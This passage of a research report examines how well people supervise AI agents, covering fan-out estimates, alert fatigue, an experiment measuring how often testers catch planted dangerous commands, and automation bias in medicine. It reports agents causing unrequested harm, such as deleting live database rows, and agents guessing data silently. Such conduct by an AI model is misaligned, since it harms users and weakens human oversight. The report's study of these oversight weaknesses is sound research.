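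The figure of 43 is the number of cars one person can help when the cars request it. It doesn't measure how many cars that person could check for mistakes. A car may not request help when it makes a mistake, because its system can have high confidence in a wrong decision. The assistant can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it.

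### Several coding agents at once

The closest evidence for office work comes from programmers. The figures in the previous section suggest that people who give a coding agent typical requests have little time to supervise a second one. Claude Code's median turn lasted 45 seconds, and in separate data the median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes. Treating these as neglect time and interaction time gives a fan-out of about 1.5. If a turn lasted 45 minutes, as only the very longest did, the same calculation would give 33. Developers who run several agents must either give them longer tasks or leave them waiting.

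In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three, which eight of the 14 reported. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, though one person could hand small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. They usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first. On average, they spent 45% of their coding time with parallel sessions, 49% with a single one and 6% without AI.

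They had trouble keeping track of their agents. One returned to a window and could not remember what the agent in it had been told to do. Several found that an agent, much like the drones, had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, and half kept written logs of what each agent had done and decided.

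Two coding agents that edit the same file can undo each other's work, and 11 of the 14 developers divided their projects to prevent this. One who hadn't done so spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. The robot studies mostly leave this problem out. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, assume that the robots are identical and their tasks independent. When tasks overlap, an extra agent can reduce the total output, which the fan-out formula doesn't allow for.

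Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot around these habits. Its planner works out which tasks would involve the same files or depend on each other's results, then proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. A logger records each session in full and keeps shorter summaries. A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer, and an agent's card blinks when that agent is stuck.

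In August, 16 other developers from the company tried ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small software projects, with six tasks and 20 minutes per project. They used ParallelPilot for one project and ordinary coding tools for the other, and the order varied from person to person.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
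| People who finished all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt their interventions worked (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With ParallelPilot, throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at the busiest moment. They found the agents easier to track, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup. The benefit may have been larger than these figures show, because people who finished all six tasks had nothing more to do, and most of those who used the tool first applied its lessons when they later worked without it. But ParallelPilot does some of the planning itself, so part of the gain may come from automated planning rather than better supervision. The trial tested the tool only as a whole, so it can't separate the two effects.

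The gains in perceived control and successful intervention were too small to distinguish from chance, though with only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Participants' ratings suggested that they knew much better when an agent needed attention but felt hardly more able to correct it. Some thought the tool had made them less familiar with the work. Before, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tedious but kept the details fresh. Once the dashboard did this for them, one participant admitted to "not thinking as hard", and another became less likely to inspect the work in depth.

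The trial did not measure whether participants missed more errors. Neither setup required anyone to review the code, and the researchers checked only that a completed task corresponded to a real change. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their ordinary tools. The 63% is good evidence that a tool like this can keep more agents busy, but not that one person can safely oversee more of them.

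### Catching errors takes longer than keeping agents busy

Two of the ParallelPilot researchers had already studied whether a better record of an agent's steps helps people find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question, with 12 people in each. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to look things up and carry out errands, which is closer to most office work than coding is.

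Participants in the first study ran three errands at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, collecting recipes and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets with annual passes. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. Another participant believed a log that listed three items added to the basket, when there were only two. The study had no group doing one errand at a time, so it can't show how much multitasking contributed to these problems. Participants could see the full record, but many found it too long and repetitive to read.

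In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter presentations. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. People took longer over this last version. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is uncertain and less informative than the participants' explanations. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart shows those steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly.

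The final study put the checklist into the full record, with links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this design and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original display (35 of 48 judgments) and 77% with the new design (37 of 48). The published results imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

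It did make people faster at correctly identifying wrong answers, cutting the average time from 271 seconds to 230. It also made them more confident, particularly when they were mistaken. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This is worrying for anyone supervising several agents, because a confident reviewer moves on to the next one. The sample is small, and the agent ran on GPT-5, which is well behind current models. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

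The study also gives a rough time for a careful check, which the previous section's estimates left out. Participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, with a soft limit of five, and still missed almost half of the errors. Including this checking time has a large effect on fan-out. The table again assumes that an agent works for 15 minutes at a time and that answering its questions takes one minute. All the times in the table except the four-minute check are invented.

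| What the supervisor does each time | Minutes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the agent's questions | 1 | 16 |
| Answers and skims the result | 2.5 | 7 |
| Answers and checks for four minutes | 5 | 4 |
| Answers and redoes the work | 15 | 2 |

One supervisor could truthfully report keeping 16 agents busy and another that four of the same agents were too many, because they would be doing different jobs. At the rate in the study, even the supervisor with four agents would miss nearly half of the errors and have no time left for anything else.

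Neglect time also varies with the job. A user can see when a robot has hit a rock and stopped. But Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot can look effective while it heads into a dead end, and an agent comparing the wrong prices looks as busy as one comparing the right ones. Neglect time ends when the agent stops if the aim is to keep agents working, but if the aim is to catch errors, it should end at the first mistake that matters, which may come much earlier and without any visible sign.

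For these reasons, a limit such as "five agents per person" would be too strict for some work and too lax for other work. Someone whose agents sort support tickets, where mistakes are obvious and easy to reverse, could probably supervise more of them than someone whose agents answer clients, as Ines's agent does. People can also supervise more agents when software can check the results, because they have less to do themselves.

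A company can instead find its own limit by experiment. Olsen and Goodrich describe adding machines one at a time until performance stops improving, which takes many trials but requires no estimate of neglect time. The limit depends on how the company measures performance. Long and colleagues counted completed tasks, and a company that counted only correct ones might have to stop adding agents sooner. It would also need somebody to check the finished work independently, because the supervisor would have approved work containing errors they had missed.

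## What repeated alerts and approval requests do to attention

The estimates so far assume that a reviewer checks the fiftieth request of the day as carefully as the first. But people tend to pay less attention to warnings and requests as they receive more of them, especially when most prove harmless. Hospitals and security teams call this alert fatigue. The term covers at least three effects, and a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

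### Habituation, long watches and rare targets

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly without consequence. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment on software permission warnings. People heeded the warnings much less over time, but the decline was far smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Habituation can also begin almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports brain scans in which activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. An employee who sees the same approval box all day may come to respond to it without taking in the command inside.

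The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect occasional signals during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of its hand, and 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

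Psychologists still disagree about the cause (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, *Advances in vigilance research*, 2026). Tired watchers may become worse at telling a signal from background noise, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or have turned away. In that case, a clearer display would not help much.

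The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss rare targets, and it can occur even when people aren't tired or bored. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity (how well people can tell a target from everything else) from criterion (how much evidence people need before they report one). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity. It shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but the true figure is probably lower because small studies reported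 the biggest shifts. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

A change of criterion can make a reviewer look better even though she misses more harmful actions. In the first section's example, Ines stopped 16 of 20 harmful actions and 49 of 980 harmless ones. If she can still tell them apart equally well but wants stronger evidence before stopping anything, her false alarms might fall from 5% of harmless actions to 1%. Under the standard model of signal detection, which uses two bell curves of equal width, her catch rate would then fall from 80% to 56%. She would stop about 11 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones. More than half of her stops would be correct, compared with a quarter before, and her colleagues would complain less about delays, but she would miss nine harmful actions instead of four.

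| Effect | What drives it | What has reduced it in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same warning repeatedly | Changing the warning's appearance |
| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch without a break | Breaks, interruptions, feedback |
| Low-prevalence effect | Rarity of the target | Making targets more common, including by planting known ones |

Feedback is an awkward case. It helped Mackworth's watchers, but Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right. The likely reason is that nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there had been no target, which taught people not to expect one. Feedback seems to help more when it comes with planted targets, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). (A later section covers such tests.)

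### One dangerous command among routine requests

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They worked in a test environment where the agent asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

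The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
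| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having people check the commands that the classifier allowed would have added very little in this experiment. Testers stopped 6 of those 116 commands (about 5%), which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Many of the same commands were apparently hard for both people and the classifier to recognize, so their catch rates can't be combined as if their mistakes were independent.

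Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation and the vigilance decrement would both produce a decline like this. Differences between testers may also have contributed, because someone who approves everything without reading reaches the fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

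The decline accounts for few of the misses, whatever caused it. If every tester had done as well as the fresh ones, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 83%. Testers may have missed so many from the start because they brought habits from earlier work with similar prompts, expected nothing dangerous in a coding study, or failed to understand the commands. The experiment can't show which of these explanations apply, but it suggests that shorter sessions alone would not make people good at this task.

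There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to an office. The testers were probably less careful because they had no code, customers or reputation of their own at stake, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier. The experiment used the kind of commands that the classifier exists to block. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment.

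These objections weaken the comparison with the classifier more than they weaken the finding about people. Even if real users caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only 54% of them. In the study of a web-browsing agent described in the previous section, people also caught 54% of wrong answers when they spent nearly four minutes on each.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have their own work at stake. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The safety systems may also have flagged more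 trivial problems in auto mode, which would lower its share of serious harm even if it were no safer.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because it doesn't measure whether people reject the right requests. If 2% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and so would a careless one who rejected 2% at random.

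Claude Code users accept almost every command, but when it presents a plan for a whole task before starting, they reject the plan 39% of the time. This suggests they are still willing to disagree with the agent. One explanation is that plans arrive less often, describe something the user cares about and are easier to judge than a line of code. But plans may also need changing more often than commands do, and rejecting one can be an ordinary step in refining it. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more errors in them.

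The approval rate also leaves out requests that people have turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer) to run without an approval request. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Across all users, 62% had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company that measured only the remaining requests could conclude that its employees were reviewing their agents' work when they had turned off most of the reviews.

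### More approvals and fewer comments on GitHub

A single session can't show what happens over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents for public projects on GitHub. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

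| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on the code fell by 22%. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

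Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, while those with steady approval rates commented about as much as before. The pull requests did not get smaller, so later ones weren't obviously easier to approve. In the same projects, the approval rate for human work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while the rate for agents' work rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. When the researchers estimated the effects of experience and calendar date together for each reviewer, approvals tracked experience much more closely than the date.

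The same results could come from justified trust. Coding agents improved during 2025, and reviewers who see better code should approve more of it. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely, and they treat the drop in comments as evidence against this explanation. But reviewers usually comment to point out a problem, so they would comment less on better code even if they read every line. For the same reason, part of the link between rising approvals and falling comments would exist however closely reviewers read.

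Their other evidence has similar weaknesses. Approval rates for human work would not rise just because agents had improved, so the comparison fits both explanations. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, but either the reviewers or all three agents could have changed. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and with a median of 17 reviews each, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

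Review times also don't show whether reviewers had become too lenient. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time when nobody was looking at the code. Reviewers could have been reading more slowly, working through a longer queue or leaving agents' work until last. Judging their leniency would require data on the quality of the code they approved, which is missing. More defects per change in later approvals would mean that reviewers had become too lenient, while fewer would mean that their trust was at least partly justified.

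Both explanations can apply to the same reviewer, who may be right to spend less time on an agent that rarely makes mistakes and still become worse at catching the few it makes. Anthropic's experiment avoids this ambiguity because the commands were dangerous by design, so approving them was wrong even if the reviewer had good reason to trust the agent.

### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

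Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may cause harm, and they can usually override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drugs that may interact. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies.

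An override may well be correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which experts compared overrides with published guidelines and patients' records. The share the experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63% for allergy warnings in every study that reported it, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. Experts within a study generally agreed with one another, so the wide range probably reflects differences in the hospitals' alerts and the studies' standards, and an average across the studies would not mean much.

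People are often right to ignore alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 medications whose warnings doctors frequently overrode, and only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones.

A high override rate is poor evidence of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that nurses may override an alert because it is a duplicate or the case is a known exception. Research has mostly lacked a better measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts, but only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, and that measure was just the number of alerts.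 They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but unlike an override rate, it would not count a doctor's justified overrides as fatigue.

### What each further alert does

People who receive more alerts tend to pay less attention to each one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If the effect compounds, two extra reminders would roughly halve the acceptance rate.

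Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, by 10% for every five percentage points. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, which suggests that clutter within each visit was a bigger problem than the length of the working day.

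These are comparisons between clinicians, not results from an experiment that added reminders. Ignoring reminders may partly cause clinicians to receive more of them, because an ignored reminder may come back at the next visit and add to both the total and the repeats.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation, which they called "desensitization", by tracking six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated. But the researchers cite an earlier randomized study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may have been used to the format before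 the new ones appeared.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) studied a newly introduced alert at a hospital campus in Singapore that none of the 1,152 doctors had seen before. The alert warned about urinary catheters left in for a long time, which raise the risk of infection. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record and kept returning until somebody gave a reason for leaving the catheter in or ordered its removal. Over 20 months, it appeared 66,049 times for 1,874 patients, and doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth. Nearly three quarters of all the alerts were on screen for less than three seconds.

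To estimate each doctor's habit, the researchers used a simple learning formula:

new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (latest action − old habit strength)

The latest action counts as 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and habit strength starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise habit strength to 0.40, and sixty raise it to 0.95. From interns to senior specialists, doctors with stronger habits by this measure were more likely to dismiss the next alert and to do it quickly.

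But the formula is close to a running average of a doctor's past dismissals, so it would also predict future dismissals if the alert simply remained irrelevant. For example, a doctor responsible for a patient's heart may have left the catheter to a colleague every time. A quick dismissal is also ambiguous, because nobody needs six seconds to recognize a message for the sixtieth time. Still, a doctor who recognizes it that quickly has probably not asked whether this patient still needs the catheter, which is the question the alert was meant to prompt.

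The timing of alerts may also have made clinicians more likely to dismiss them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said in interviews that they tended to dismiss alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. An employee is likely to do the same with an approval request that interrupts a presentation.

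### Whether cutting alerts helps

If useless alerts wear down attention, removing them should improve responses to the rest. The usual evidence is a fall in the override rate, which can be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug warnings. Suppose the pharmacists had received 100 warnings and accepted 7. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, and the override rate would fall to 86% even if their attention had not improved. They would still save the time they had spent on the 50 useless warnings.

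In a randomized trial between September 2018 and September 2019, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to a system that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations after the switch (plausible range 5% to 18%), after adjusting for differences between units and patients. Four of the units had not used such alerts before, so part of the improvement may have come from introducing good alerts rather than removing bad ones. Even so, the trial shows that a short list of relevant warnings can change what doctors do.

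Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed any clinical outcome. The other 39 could provide evidence that doctors clicked differently, but not that patients were safer.

### Security teams and alerts that nobody opens

When security teams watch for intruders in a company's computers, the base rate is usually far lower than in Ines's example. If software examines a million events a day, catches all ten malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, only about 1% of the team's roughly 1,010 alerts are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits the researcher Stefan Axelsson with formally setting out this problem and describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

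The same survey suggests tracking the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. By its definition, a team has alert fatigue when the uninvestigated rate, the false-positive rate or the decline in decision quality exceeds a limit the team has set. The uninvestigated rate is more practical than the hospitals' override rate because a growing pile of unopened alerts is easy to see.

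Approval requests may create no such pile, because an overloaded employee can hurry through every one and leave a complete record of approvals.

Teams also write exceptions to suppress false alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), these exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of detection rules. Claude Code's permission rules could build up similarly, because each one saves its author some interruptions and nobody has an obvious reason to remove it later. A company that gives every employee an agent could put expiry dates on these rules, so that someone has to decide whether each is still justified.

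### What carries over to shadow agents

The hospital percentages don't transfer directly, because overriding a warning and approving a draft have different consequences. A doctor who carelessly dismisses a drug warning loses a second opinion, but has already made the decision, usually with some knowledge of the patient. When Ines approves a reply that her agent drafted overnight, she may be considering the matter for the first time. If she approves it carelessly, it may be sent without any person having thought it through.

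The underlying effects probably transfer, since they appear in tasks as different as watching a dial, searching medical images and approving commands. Their strength will depend on how many requests an employee gets. At 15 a day, Ines would never reach the point in a session at which Anthropic's testers did worst. With ten times as much work and the same escalation rate, she would pass 50 requests before lunch. But even 15 a day comes to 225 over three working weeks, and Vance and colleagues found substantial habituation over three weeks. Breaks would do little to reduce this habituation. Varying how the requests look might help, and so might combining repeated requests about the same client into one.

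Better agents make harmful actions rarer, which makes each one harder to catch. Suppose the base rate in Ines's example falls from 2% to 0.2%, and her catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. In 1,000 actions she now misses one harmful action instead of four, so the company is safer overall. But at two minutes per action, she still spends 33 hours on reviews, and she now catches one harmful action instead of 16. The drop to 50% is a guess. Most of the low-prevalence experiments that Caruso and colleagues analyzed used targets in 2% to 5% of images, so there is much less evidence about rates as low as 0.2%.

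Ordinary office feedback may push her further in the same direction. If she holds up a harmless email, the client complains about the delay that afternoon, but she may not find out for months, or ever, that she approved a harmful one. She would then learn from experience that stopping the agent causes trouble and approving its work doesn't. None of these studies tested this in an office, but it follows from how people in the laboratory adjusted to feedback about their mistakes.

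Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals. Rotation is difficult when each agent belongs to one employee, because a colleague who takes over Ines's requests for a week doesn't know her clients. Long runs are a poor sign of inattention when harmful actions are rare. If 2% of actions are harmful, even a perfect reviewer would approve an average of 49 in a row before stopping one.

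A falling catch rate is better evidence of fatigue than a rising approval rate, but measuring it requires requests whose right answer the company already knows. Ray and colleagues' proposal also requires a baseline, so a company would have to start measuring in the first weeks after it hands out the agents. By the time anyone suspects a problem, employees may already have approved thousands of requests.

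## Why reviewers accept an agent's mistakes

Ines can approve a mistake on the first request of the day, before she is tired or used to the approval box, because automation bias doesn't take time to build up. The draft in front of her looks finished, so she starts from it instead of from the client's message. Breaks and fewer requests help with fatigue, but they may do little about automation bias.

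Suppose a client asks why a transfer has not settled and also mentions a new address. If the agent's draft covers only the transfer, Ines may not notice that the address is missing. Psychologists call this an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Now suppose the draft attributes the delay to a wrong account number, but the record beside it shows that the number is right. If Ines approves the draft, she makes an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

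She can catch the wrong account number by comparing the draft with the record, but to catch the missing address she has to know what the reply should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, likewise finds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

### From cockpits to mammograms

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and accurate instruments.

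A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors to where people direct their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about. Someone supervising several agents is often in that position.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment, done by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

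### Doctors who consult language models

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to get unaltered suggestions and the other half to get suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

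| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14 points across all six cases (plausible range 8 to 20). If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. Six cases are too few for alert fatigue to explain much of the gap.

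All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Such a course clearly doesn't prevent automation bias. It may reduce it, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another experiment, with 223 health professionals, wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided.

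Doctors can also be more accurate overall with AI while still accepting some of its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether any of the citations supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

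CORA's errors occurred naturally rather than being planted. Chanda and colleagues examined how the physicians handled them by looking at cases where advice could change the result.

| | Started wrong and adopted CORA's correct answer | Started right and resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a citation supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Physician thought no citation did | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

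Physicians here gave up a correct answer mostly when they thought a source backed the wrong one, so linking an agent's claims to sources may not keep reviewers from accepting its mistakes. The numbers are small, and because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably.

Relying on the citations was reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians also failed to adopt a correct answer from CORA more often (61 times) than they abandoned their own correct answer when CORA was wrong (17 times). Making them suspicious of everything CORA said could therefore have lowered their accuracy.

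### Drafts in the doctor's own name

The experiment most like Ines's job is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. It involved 20 primary care doctors at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

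*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal properly with the problem in each faulty draft. According to Medical Economics, all but one doctor sent at least one error. Only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, so some doctors must have changed the wording and left the mistake in. A company therefore can't treat an edit as proof that the employee checked the content.

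Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. No group wrote its own replies, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes doctors would have made without AI. The patients were also fictional, and a doctor who knew the patient might have caught more mistakes.

### Errors that people catch more often

Reviewers do much better in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. None of the AI's errors were planted, and it was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is only 0.2% of assisted readings, mainly because the AI was so rarely wrong, but it is 10% of the wrong predictions, which is well below the rates in the experiments with planted errors.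 The pathologists had the evidence in front of them, so they could check a prediction without looking anything up.

Human review also worked well on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence sound odd, which may be why reviewers found so many of them. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, so they may be harder to notice.

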